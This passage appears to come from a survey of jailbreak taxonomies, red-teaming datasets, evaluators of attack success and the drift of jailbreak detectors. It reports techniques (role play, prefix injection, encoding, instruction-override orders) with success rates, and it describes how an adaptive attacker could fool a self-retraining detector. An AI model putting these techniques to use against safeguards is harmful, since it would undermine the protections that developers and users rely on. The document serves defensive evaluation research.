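Iyer and colleagues had two experts label 115 attacks, working from descriptions in papers instead of actual prompts. Agreement between the experts (kappa) was 0.70 across the 507 leaves and 0.84 across 24 broader cells, each combining one of four targets of attack with one of six kinds of technique. In 29 of the 34 disagreements about leaves, one expert accepted the leaf that Gemini had chosen and the other wanted a more specific one nearby. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reclassified 200 attacks and chose the same target as Gemini for 94.5% of them, the same cell for 80.5% and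 the same leaf for 63.0%. Technique seems harder to label than target, because most of the attacks that changed cell changed only in technique, often between persuasion and obfuscation.

The taxonomy paper *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* describes its labelling but gives no agreement figure, and Giarrusso and colleagues don't publish one for their taxonomy either.

Many published kappas don't measure agreement on which technique an attack uses. Shen and colleagues checked whether people could tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), *JailMeter* (2026) and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) report agreement on whether an attack succeeded, as do Rao and colleagues.

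| Source | What people had to decide | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Don't Listen To Me* | Technique | 0.873 |
| Iyer and colleagues | Technique and target | 0.70 (leaves), 0.84 (cells) |
| Shen and colleagues | Jailbreak or ordinary prompt | 0.925 |
| *JailMeter* | Success | 0.86 |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Success | 0.80 |
| Rao and colleagues | Success | 0.6 |
| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | Success | "poor to fair" |

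A high kappa for success matters when comparing success rates, but it doesn't show that the technique labels in the same dataset are reliable. Agreement on success probably depends on how precisely researchers define it. *AI Security Leaderboard* counted an answer as a success only if it was relevant to the attacker's goal, gave usable help and, for technical requests, was specific enough for an expert to check. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and urges researchers to state such criteria and report how they validated their method of applying them.

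### An exercise with 48 students

Giarrusso and colleagues used their taxonomy to label attacks from an exercise with 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some of the nine tasks were to get the model to produce biased, private, dangerous or false content. Others were to make it break an arbitrary rule in its standing instructions, reveal a hidden word, or reveal the instructions themselves.

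The exercise produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking messages each. Of these, 185 succeeded (13.6%). The team labelled the dialogues by hand:

| Category | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
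| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| *Outside the families:* automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| *Outside the families:* no technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The automatic attacks had the highest success rate. The students had no time to run search programs, but they could paste in trigger phrases that earlier researchers had found with such programs. All seven families succeeded more often than plain requests, which worked 6.4% of the time.

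The order of the families is much less certain, partly because the labels overlap. The successes in the table add up to 330, although only 185 dialogues succeeded. If a student combined role play with an order to ignore earlier instructions and the model complied, the dialogue counts as a success for both impersonation and goal conflict, even if one of them contributed nothing. Impersonation appears in half of all dialogues, so its success rate partly reflects the other techniques students combined it with.

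The tasks also differed in difficulty. Attempts to break the arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, which Giarrusso and colleagues say skewed the overall results. Suppose two techniques work equally well, succeeding 48% of the time on that task and 10% on the others. If students use the first on that task in 20 of 100 dialogues and never use the second there, the overall rates will be 17.6% and 10%. That gap is about as large as the one between the best and worst families in the table. The paper gives success rates for each technique on each task, which allows a fairer comparison, but the 185 successes are spread over nine tasks and 31 techniques, so there are very few for each combination.

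The counts are small even before they are split by task. The 95% confidence intervals for data poisoning (about 13% to 23%) and encoding (about 6% to 15%) overlap. The true uncertainty is larger, because these intervals treat the dialogues as independent even though the average student produced 28 of them.

The ranking also depends on where the team drew the boundaries between families. The taxonomy places automatically found triggers under obfuscation, but the annotators counted them separately. Moving the 51 automatic attacks into the encoding family would raise its success rate from 9.4% to about 13.2%, assuming none of them already had that label, and would move it from last to fourth of the seven families.

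The same caution applies to combinations. Giarrusso and colleagues call prefix injection plus objective juxtaposition the most effective pair. Prefix injection usually tells the model how to begin its answer, and objective juxtaposition sets a legitimate aim beside a harmful one. The pair succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues, or 30%. But all combined attacks that included prefix injection had an overall success rate of 31.1%, so there is no sign that adding objective juxtaposition helped.

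### Giving the taxonomy to a detector

Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5, with and without the taxonomy, on 91 successful jailbreak dialogues from the students' exercise. They excluded dialogues from the tasks about rules, hidden words and instructions because they considered malicious intent too subjective to judge in those tasks. GPT-5 read the user's messages and had to name a technique or answer "benign".

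GPT-5 caught 58 of the jailbreaks both with and without the taxonomy, and missed 18 both ways. It caught another 13 only with the taxonomy and 2 only without it, so adding the taxonomy raised detection from 65.9% to 78.0%. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, again assuming the dialogues are independent.

The gain is therefore probably real, but it could come from flagging more dialogues of every kind instead of better distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless dialogues. Without the taxonomy, GPT-5 passed 31 of the 91 jailbreaks as benign. Flagging 11 of those 31 at random would have produced the same improvement, but a detector that did this would also flag about a third of the harmless dialogues it used to pass. The test included no harmless dialogues, so it can't show whether this happened. The largest gain, 29.4%, was on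 attempts to make the model state falsehoods. False alarms seem especially likely in this category, because the taxonomy lists false premises as a technique and users who are merely mistaken also state them.

In a second test, GPT-5 read each dialogue without the model's final answer and had to identify the techniques likely to make the model comply. The team measured recall, the share of the human annotators' labels that GPT-5 also gave. With the taxonomy, recall rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families, from 0.14 to 0.20 for the techniques below them, and from 0.17 to 0.23 at the most detailed level.

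These figures are low, but GPT-5's limitations may not be the only reason. The annotators labelled the techniques present in a dialogue, while GPT-5 had to pick the ones likely to work, which could be fewer. Without a figure for agreement between annotators, it is also hard to say how well a second person would have done. Recall ignores wrong answers too, so a model that listed all seven families every time would score 1.0 at the top level.

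Together, the two tests suggest that the taxonomy helped GPT-5 detect attacks more than it helped it identify the technique used. If so, an equally long general warning about jailbreaks might have worked just as well, but the study didn't include that comparison.

The July 2026 version of the study by Giarrusso and colleagues also still uses GPT-5, which is no longer current. *AI Security Leaderboard* covers its successor, GPT-5.5. A newer model might already recognise these techniques and gain less from a list of them, or it might make better use of a long list. Repeating the test on a current model would take little effort, and adding harmless dialogues would show whether any improvement comes with more false alarms.

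## Checking what red-teaming datasets cover

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red-teaming dataset is a collection of such attacks, or of harmful requests that testers turn into attacks. A good score is hard to interpret unless evaluators know which techniques the dataset contains, and they can use a taxonomy to check.

### Raw and weighted coverage

To audit a dataset, the auditor assigns each test case to a leaf of the taxonomy and counts the leaves that remain empty. The auditor then weights each leaf by how often attackers use that technique:

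- Raw coverage = leaves with at least one test case ÷ all leaves
- Weighted coverage = attacks that use a covered leaf ÷ all attacks

Suppose the publisher with the crime-novel chatbot labels each attempt by a reader to learn the murderer's name as one of six techniques. The publisher can choose between two test sets of 100 prompts each.

| Leaf | Share of readers' attempts | Prompts in set A | Prompts in set B |
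|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 50% | 70 | 0 |
| False authority | 25% | 30 | 0 |
| Rare language | 10% | 0 | 25 |
| Morse code | 8% | 0 | 25 |
| Text drawn as a picture | 5% | 0 | 25 |
| Invented example answers | 2% | 0 | 25 |
| **Raw coverage** | | **33%** | **67%** |
| **Weighted coverage** | | **75%** | **25%** |

Set A tests the techniques most readers use now, while Set B tests techniques that few readers use but that could become more common once the publisher has blocked role play. The publisher needs both figures, but the list of empty leaves is probably more useful than either because it shows which prompts to write next.

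Good weights are hard to get. A company can count attacks in its own traffic, but outsiders have to rely on collections of prompts that people posted or sent, such as those from Shen and colleagues and Piet and colleagues. Counting mentions in research papers is easier, but it measures what researchers study. GCG appears in hundreds of papers, though few chatbot users are likely to run the search program it requires.

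Test cases with several labels cause another problem. A prompt that combines Morse code, role play and false authority would count towards three leaves of the taxonomy without testing how the chatbot handles any of the three techniques alone.

### An audit of six benchmarks

*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, by Iyer and colleagues, is the largest audit of this kind. It covers 932 papers from 2023 to mid-2026, drawn from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for language models. The team used Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every named attack on finished models in each paper, leaving out attacks that tamper with training. This produced 6,366 mentions from 863 of the papers, and the team then merged mentions of the same attack.

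The team designed its own hierarchy. Of its 507 leaves, 316 are for jailbreaking, 47 for prompt injection, 35 for extracting private information, 26 for disrupting a service and 6 for interfering with how the model generates text. The other 77 are for generation methods. The papers contain attacks for 401 of the leaves. The team added the remaining 106 from other security literature or by reasoning about possible threats, so a count of empty leaves would include many techniques that no paper in the collection mentions.

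The audit counted cells instead of leaves. Iyer and colleagues read each benchmark's documentation to place it in their grid of four targets and six kinds of technique. They began with HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether models answer harmful requests under attack. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether hidden instructions can misdirect models that use tools. HarmBench covers four cells, two of them only partly, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the same two additional cells. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%). Adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which are also built on harmful requests, fills no new cells.

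The share of leaves in covered cells is much higher, at about 80%, but a benchmark can cover a cell without testing every leaf in it. HarmBench has 18 attack methods, and its four cells contain 364 leaves. Even if each method tested a different leaf, HarmBench would test only about 5% of the leaves in those cells.

The obfuscation cell, for example, contains 125 leaves, and Iyer and colleagues count it as fully covered because HarmBench has at least five methods there. All of those methods are search programs, such as GCG and its relatives, and none puts a request into a cipher, Base64 or a rare language. A developer could therefore do well in this cell without testing any of the disguises that Llama Guard 3 mostly missed in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

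The 25% figure understates coverage of jailbreaks in one respect, because much of the grid concerns other aims, such as running up the cost of a service. HarmBench covers four of the six cells in the row for getting past safety training. It does not cover the cells for jailbreaks hidden in outside material and for attacks on the model's internals.

Iyer and colleagues prefer cells to leaves because the most-studied areas have the most leaves, so counting leaves favors benchmarks that test popular attacks. That is a good reason to use cells to find neglected kinds of threat, but a cell with 125 leaves is too coarse for choosing test cases.

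Even checking coverage leaf by leaf reveals little about combinations of techniques. Only one of the 316 jailbreaking leaves is for hybrid and composite attacks, and a benchmark could fill it with a single prompt. The other 315 leaves could form 49,455 pairs. Most of those pairs are probably not worth testing, but filling the hybrid leaf with one combination is almost no evidence that a benchmark covers the others.

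### The main datasets compared

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, are mainly lists of harmful requests, which testers turn into jailbreaks by running attack methods on them. HarmBench's list grew out of a 2023 competition, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). JailbreakBench has a shorter list, concentrates on text, and supports tests in which the attack adapts to a defence.

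Both test attacks that fit into one message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) showed how much this can miss in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They gave experienced human testers up to 30 minutes per attempt to get answers to 240 HarmBench requests through ordinary conversation. The testers attacked four defended models, and the team also ran six automated attacks on three of them. On those three, the humans' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of all six automated attacks. On the fourth, the humans succeeded on 70.4% of the requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison because the humans and the programs worked under different conditions. Still, about 92% of the humans' successes on these requests took more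 than one turn.

The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset contains only the successful conversations, so it can't show which tactics work most often. The testers labeled each conversation with a single dominant tactic, although many combine several.

*SafeDialBench* (2025) also contains multi-turn conversations. Its developers generated them with several language models, had people annotate them and experts review them, and wrote a protocol for updating the dataset. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, finds that most datasets neglect long conversations and languages other than English. The dialogues of Giarrusso and colleagues, which are long and mostly in Italian, are an exception.

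In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe version 0.7 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which covers only single-message attacks. They argue that earlier benchmarks chose attacks without a stated reason, so famous jailbreaks crowded out less visible ones. Their method samples attacks from across a taxonomy. Each prompt must fit exactly one leaf of the taxonomy, and only the top tier of techniques counts towards the published results. The one-leaf rule makes scores easier to reproduce, but it applies even to prompts that combine techniques, which the benchmark also covers.

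In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) built a dataset to test detectors instead of the models those detectors protect. They leave out prompts that a program or another model has tuned against a particular target, but keep standard examples of the resulting patterns. Their reason is that a detector should block anything dangerous, whether or not it would work on a particular model. They argue that a detector's score on tuned prompts partly reflects the model they were tuned against, which makes HarmBench and JailbreakBench poor tests of detectors, even though people use them that way.

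BELLS-O applies 13 jailbreak techniques to 720 plain requests, 100 of which are harmless. A harmless request still counts as harmless after a technique is applied, so the dataset can show whether a detector reacts to the technique alone. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks on average across BELLS-O and three other datasets, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

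The newest dataset, from *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is also the largest. The researchers trained a model on about 100,000 examples from public jailbreak datasets and had it write new prompts. For each prompt, they specified a harm category, a setting and one of nine attack types, including one for combinations. The attack-type label therefore records what they requested, which may differ from what the model wrote. Because the model learned from existing jailbreaks, it is also more likely to produce variations on known techniques than new ones.

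| Dataset | Released | Source | Turns | Technique labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 2024 | List of requests, with 18 attack methods | Single | By attack method | 510 requests |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | List of requests, with attacks by programs and people | Single | By attack method | 100 requests |
| Li and colleagues | August 2024 | Experienced human testers | Mostly multiple | One dominant tactic | 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts |
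| Waibl and colleagues | June 2026 | Requests rewritten by programs and models | Single | 13 techniques | 6,406 prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | November 2026 | A model trained on earlier datasets | Single | Nine attack types | 26,554 prompts |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because a request in HarmBench can become many different jailbreaks, while a prompt in BELLS-O is already finished. Tests may also use only a small part of a large dataset. Wu and colleagues define 169 combinations of harm category, setting and attack type, and most of their tests use one prompt for each. These tests therefore use 169 of the 26,554 prompts, an average of about 19 per attack type.

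HarmBench and JailbreakBench are still used, mainly as sources of requests and points of comparison. Waibl and colleagues took some of their plain harmful requests from older datasets, including HarmBench, and Wu and colleagues compared their own dataset with both. The requests have stayed more relevant than the attack methods, since a request for help with fraud is as relevant now as it was in 2024. Some datasets have direct successors. BELLS-O replaces the BELLS benchmark, and MLCommons has moved from version 0.5 through 0.7 to 1.0. The conversations Li and colleagues collected remain a useful test of multi-turn attacks, but they show only what worked against four defences built on one small model from 2024.

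No single dataset in the table would be enough for a developer today. BELLS-O is the best starting point for testing a detector, but it has no multi-turn attacks, so a developer would also need a set of multi-turn conversations.

### Two limits of a coverage figure

A coverage figure leaves out techniques that are missing from the taxonomy. If a fifth of the attempts on the publisher's chatbot used a seventh technique that its list lacked, set A would cover 60% of all attempts, not 75%. The publisher would notice only if it counted the attempts that fit none of the six leaves.

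The audit by Iyer and colleagues includes 544 test cases from InjecAgent in which hidden instructions are meant to make a model leak private information. The grid cell for that combination has no leaves, although the team considers such attacks possible, so an audit by leaves would have had no obvious place for these cases. This gap was visible because the benchmark included something the taxonomy lacked, but the audit can't reveal a technique that is missing from both.

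Iyer and colleagues checked for missing attacks in two ways. First, an expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks, of which Gemini had extracted 76. The nine it missed were all lesser-known. Second, the team compared its collection of papers with the references of an independent survey. Only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant papers were in the collection, but the techniques from the other 18 were already in the taxonomy because other papers had described them. This suggests that the taxonomy is fairly complete for published techniques, though neither check could detect unpublished attacks.

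A covered leaf may also contain little variety. AdvBench, an early list of 520 harmful requests, includes several dozen that essentially ask how to build a bomb, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Techniques can repeat too. All 70 role-play prompts in set A might use the same speech by the same detective, with a different question at the end. A detector that recognised the speech would score 100% on the leaf but might miss a role play about a librarian.

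Automated generation makes it easy to introduce repetition by accident. Waibl and colleagues pass all 720 requests through a few fixed encodings, which tests many payloads but few forms of encoding. Wu and colleagues remove exact duplicates but deliberately keep prompts with similar meanings. An auditor can check for repetition by removing the payload from each prompt and counting how many different texts remain in each leaf of the taxonomy.

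Prompts written by a model can also share a style. While building the plain requests behind BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues noticed that a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful ones, well above the other detectors. Another Mistral model had written some of those requests. After the team had these reworded, the small model's score fell to 94%, while other detectors' scores barely changed. A leaf whose prompts come from one model may therefore favour detectors from the same family.

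### Disagreement over whether an attack succeeded

Even a dataset with good coverage gives unreliable success rates if researchers can't accurately tell which attacks worked. Tests often produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually use an automated evaluator to classify each attack as a success or failure based on the request and the answer.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six of these evaluators on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. One set has 400 answers, including refusals. The other has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none containing an explicit refusal. People judged 73 of those 330 (22%) to be successful jailbreaks. Five of the evaluators need a general language model as the judge, and Mu used the same model for all five. The sixth, from HarmBench, is a classifier trained for the task.

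The best evaluator, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. JailbreakBench's evaluator, which asks for a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set. Mu's figures imply that it counted 85 answers as successes, 30 of which were failures. It also missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancel, so the attack success rate it measured, 26%, is close to the 22% from the human labels.

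*JailMeter*, the paper that introduced the set of 330 answers, had earlier tested other evaluators on it, most of them using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows success rates derived from its published results.

| Evaluator | Answers counted as successes | Share of those that people also counted |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22% | – |
| Refusal keywords, then Llama Guard | 0% | – |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 69% |
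| *JailMeter* | 22% | 93% |
| HarmBench's questions, put to GPT-4o mini | 34% | 53% |
| Chu and colleagues' criteria | 92% | 24% |

The same attacks on the same model could appear to fail every time or to succeed nine times in ten, depending on the evaluator. Evaluators disagree partly because they define success differently. *JailMeter* requires a complete answer to the harmful request, while Chu and colleagues also accept partial or indirect help. A reported success rate is therefore close to uninformative unless the paper names its evaluator.

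The judging model matters too. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, had an F1 score of 37.5% in the *JailMeter* tests and 85.0% in Mu's. F1 combines the share of real successes that an evaluator finds with the share of its claimed successes that are real. Mu used a newer judging model from the Qwen family, with its safety training removed so it would not refuse to read harmful text. The set-ups also differed in other ways, so the new model may not account for the whole improvement.

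Both sets of answers come from teams that also proposed an evaluator, which Mu lists as a limitation. The 400 answers come from the developers of JADES, so its win there deserves some caution. Its win on the other set is more convincing because that set comes from a competing team. Different judges can also produce similar success rates. Wu and colleagues scored their main attack with two judging models and got 64.5% and 62.7%.

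As with detectors' false alarms, an evaluator's errors matter most when real successes are rare. JADES counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in the larger set as successes. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and an evaluator with that same error rate catches 90% of the real successes. The measured success rate would be about 7.5%, nearly four times the true figure. The error rate might be lower in practice because obvious refusals are easier to judge, but a developer could still mistake the evaluator's errors for a weakness in the model.

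Comparisons between techniques may also be unreliable, because some jailbreaks change the answer as well as the question. For example, a role play can surround the answer with a story, and *JailMeter* finds that this extra material misleads judging models. One leaf may show a higher success rate than another only because its answers are harder to judge. People would need to check a sample of verdicts from each leaf, since a single sample from the whole dataset could miss errors concentrated in one technique.

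## Measuring how attacks change and how fast a fixed detector decays

A dataset contains only attacks that existed when researchers collected it, but a detector has to handle whatever people send later. Drift is change over time in the mix of attacks and harmless inputs that a detector receives. Measuring drift requires prompts with reliable dates, which most jailbreak datasets lack.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

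Shen and colleagues give the most detailed history of the early attacks. Their 1,405 jailbreak prompts date from December 2022 to December 2023 and come mostly from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. To find prompts that people had copied and adapted from one another, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other. They then used a clustering program to sort similar prompts into 131 groups, which they call communities.

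About 91% of communities had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the 11 larger ones. The earliest, built around the "Do Anything Now" prompt, appeared in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October.

New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. A defender who watched only websites would have started about three weeks late on average. One community's prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its members asked one another not to post them in public. The best place to look also changed during the year, as websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreak prompts in the collection from September 2023.

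These communities reflect differences in wording rather than technique. Several of the larger ones use role play or a fictional setting but count as separate communities because their texts differ. A new community is therefore weak evidence that anyone has invented a new technique.

### A detector trained on one month of attacks

Piet and colleagues used dated prompts to test how a detector's performance changes over time. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet's team had to relabel by hand because many of its prompts had no payload or worked for only one request.

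The other 3,000 jailbreaks simulate what people might have used. They come from just 76 exploits on the JailbreakChat website. The team recovered users' votes from archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day, choosing between two rules with equal probability:

- Novices pick what is popular: P(i) = vᵢ / Σvⱼ
- Experienced users pick what is rising: P(i) = vᵢ′ / Σvⱼ′

Here vᵢ is the votes for exploit i minus the votes against it, and vᵢ′ is the rate at which that number is growing. Negative values count as zero. The team then attached a different harmful request to each sampled jailbreak.

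The detector was a small language model fine-tuned on the first month of data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed an average of 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, with a margin of error of two percentage points across ten runs. The exact size of the increase in its miss rate, from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, is therefore uncertain.

A fixed detector's performance decays only because the traffic changes. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), detectors that received no updates kept the same score on each type of attack through every round of testing.

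Piet and colleagues did not label the exploits by technique, so the detector's extra misses could come from new techniques or from new wordings of old ones. If they come mainly from new wordings, the detector needs newer examples but the taxonomy needs no revision.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

One remedy is to retrain the detector every week on new prompts labelled by people, but labelling so many prompts is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried using human labels for only the first month and letting the detector label the rest. Each week, the current detector classified the new prompts, and the team added those labels to the training data as if they were all correct. They then trained a new detector on everything collected so far.

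Retraining the detector each week on its own labels cut the average share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This was as good as retraining on correct labels. The team attributes the result to the attacks changing slowly. Each week's detector could still recognise nearly all of the next week's jailbreaks, so its labels were nearly all right.

The way the team built the dataset probably helped too. They drew 3,000 jailbreaks from 76 exploits, so each exploit appears about 39 times on average, with only the payload changed. Once the detector has recognised an exploit and added it to its training data, later copies are easy to detect. Attackers who reworded their prompts each time would be harder to keep up with.

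The method also failed under less favourable conditions. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 3.1% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 0.2% |
| One week | None | 4.5% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 2.7% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 4.4% |
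| One week | Weekly, correct labels | 0.2% |

With only a week of human labels to start from, retraining the detector monthly was hardly better than not retraining it. Weekly retraining from the same labels was slightly worse than none, missing 2.5% of jailbreaks instead of 2.0% at a false positive rate of 1%. Retraining on only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain, to save computing time, was also worse than not retraining.

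An operator might not notice such a failure, because a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until correct labels arrive, and periodic checks may find the problem only after days or weeks (*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, 2026). A detector can't check its accuracy against labels it supplied itself, so even a team that relies on self-labelling should have people label a small sample of recent traffic.

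### Testing what a suspicious prompt can do

Self-labelling depends on the detector recognising most new attacks already, so it is a poor defence against a sudden change. For that case, Piet and colleagues built the system described earlier that tries a suspicious prompt on other harmful requests. They call it active monitoring, and it works in four steps:

1. A moderation tool reads the protected model's answer. If the answer looks harmless, the system stops there, which saves the cost of the later steps for most traffic.
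2. A language model separates the suspicious prompt into a reusable part and a payload. It does this correctly about 95% of the time.
3. The system attaches the reusable part to ten other requests, each concerning a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small test model. Without a jailbreak, this model consistently refuses all ten.
4. The moderation tool reads the ten answers. If they contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

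Suppose a reader addresses the publisher's chatbot as if it were the novel's detective and gets the murderer's name. The system would remove the question about the murderer, keep the text addressed to the detective, and test whether that text also gets the chatbot to discuss ten other forbidden subjects.

Counting kinds of harm rather than harmful answers avoids overrating prompts that work for only one request. When a prompt is long, the test model sometimes answers the original request instead of the new one. Such a prompt may produce ten harmful answers, but because they all concern the same kind of harm, it scores only one.

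At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. (The paper's introduction once mislabels this figure as the true positive rate, the share caught.) Active monitoring missed 18.5% of all attempts, including failed ones, which it is not designed to catch. The weekly retrained detector missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate, so it was much better on familiar attacks.

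Active monitoring did better than the retrained detector on attacks generated by two search programs, reversing the earlier result. This was a small held-out test, meaning that the detector had seen no examples of these techniques in training. Active monitoring caught 40% of one kind and 59% of the other, while the retrained detector caught 9% and 12%. But even among the attacks that produced a harmful answer, active monitoring missed 49% of one kind and 21% of the other, mainly because step 2 often failed when part of the prompt was nonsense.

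The retrained detector and active monitoring work better together. Of the jailbreaks that the detector missed, 57% produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring could detect three quarters of those. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts review what active monitoring finds and add new kinds of jailbreak to the detector's training data. This is probably the best use for active monitoring, since it reacts only after the model has given a harmful answer.

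### Errors per million prompts

What these rates mean in practice depends on how common jailbreaks are. They make up about a sixth of the test dataset, far more than most services would see. The WildChat data is a better guide. While cleaning it, the team found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts, or roughly 0.3%. The true share may have been higher, because the team examined only prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a model.

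At 0.3%, a million prompts contain 3,000 jailbreaks and 997,000 harmless prompts:

| Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, soon after training | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6 | 997 |
| Fixed, last month of data | 0.1% | 5.5% | 165 | 997 |
| Fixed, last month, more sensitive setting | 1% | 2.5% | 75 | 9,970 |
| Retrained weekly, last month | 0.1% | 0.3% | 9 | 997 |
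| Active monitoring, all attempts | 1% | 18.5% | 555 | 9,970 |

An operator could respond to the decay by making the old detector more sensitive. In the last month, this would catch 90 more jailbreaks per million prompts but add nearly 9,000 false alarms, or about 100 for each extra jailbreak caught. Retraining catches 156 more with no extra false alarms.

These figures apply only to handwritten, single-message attacks from 2023 that work with many payloads. Piet and colleagues note that multi-turn and single-purpose attacks could drift differently. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it.

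That assumption matters most for self-labelling. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, could keep rewording a jailbreak until the detector classified it as harmless. The weekly retraining would then use it as an example of a harmless prompt.

### Newer evidence of drift

Researchers seem to have published no comparable month-by-month study of a fixed detector since, though newer work covers parts of the problem. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026), which proposes an alarm for streams of prompts from an unknown source, still cites Piet and colleagues as its evidence that detectors decay.

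*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that the Chinese company Sangfor put into commercial service on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, the company identified 15 kinds of threat that the detector needed to learn. Before the company automated this work, its staff could handle three or four a month, so without automation they would have fallen behind.

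The paper reports F1 scores for six of the threats: three techniques and three harm categories. Here, F1 is calculated from a detector's flags instead of an evaluator's verdicts.

| Threat | Type | March detector | After six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | Technique | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| Role play | Technique | 84.1 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | Technique | 58.0 | 97.0 |
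| False claims about territory | Harm category | 21.6 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Harm category | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | Harm category | 52.4 | 98.2 |

The same March detector scored between 77 and 94 on six public benchmarks, so an evaluator who relied on those scores would have had little warning of its weakness on the threats in the table. But the table does not measure a rate of decay. Ming and colleagues chose these threats because they had caused trouble, and the detector may have been just as weak on them when it was first deployed.

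The role-play result also shows that a detector can fail on a technique by flagging too many harmless prompts. The March detector caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts, but it also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned to treat role play as a sign of harm. Many studies record only missed attacks and would have overlooked this failure.

Changes in harmless traffic can raise a detector's false-alarm rate even without any new attack. Operators usually set a detector's threshold by running the detector on harmless prompts and allowing a certain share of false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then tested them on prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of the real users' harmless prompts, depending on which model it was protecting.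 The study compared two sources of prompts rather than two dates, but gradual change in what users ask could have the same effect. The false-alarm figures in the earlier table would then be too low.

Some evidence also suggests that ordinary attackers change little. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analyzed more than two million conversations, using measures such as vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text is. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and users' messages did not become noticeably more complex or more toxic over time. The models' answers became less toxic in June 2023, and most of that improvement lasted. The paper concludes that the usual story of an escalating arms race is wrong.

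That conclusion goes too far. The trend over time comes from WildChat alone, and Creo and colleagues count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's words and the model's answer are toxic, regardless of the technique used. A polite request in Morse code would therefore count as an ordinary conversation. Attackers could also switch techniques without writing anything more complex. The study better supports the claim that most users don't become more sophisticated than the claim that the mix of techniques stays the same.

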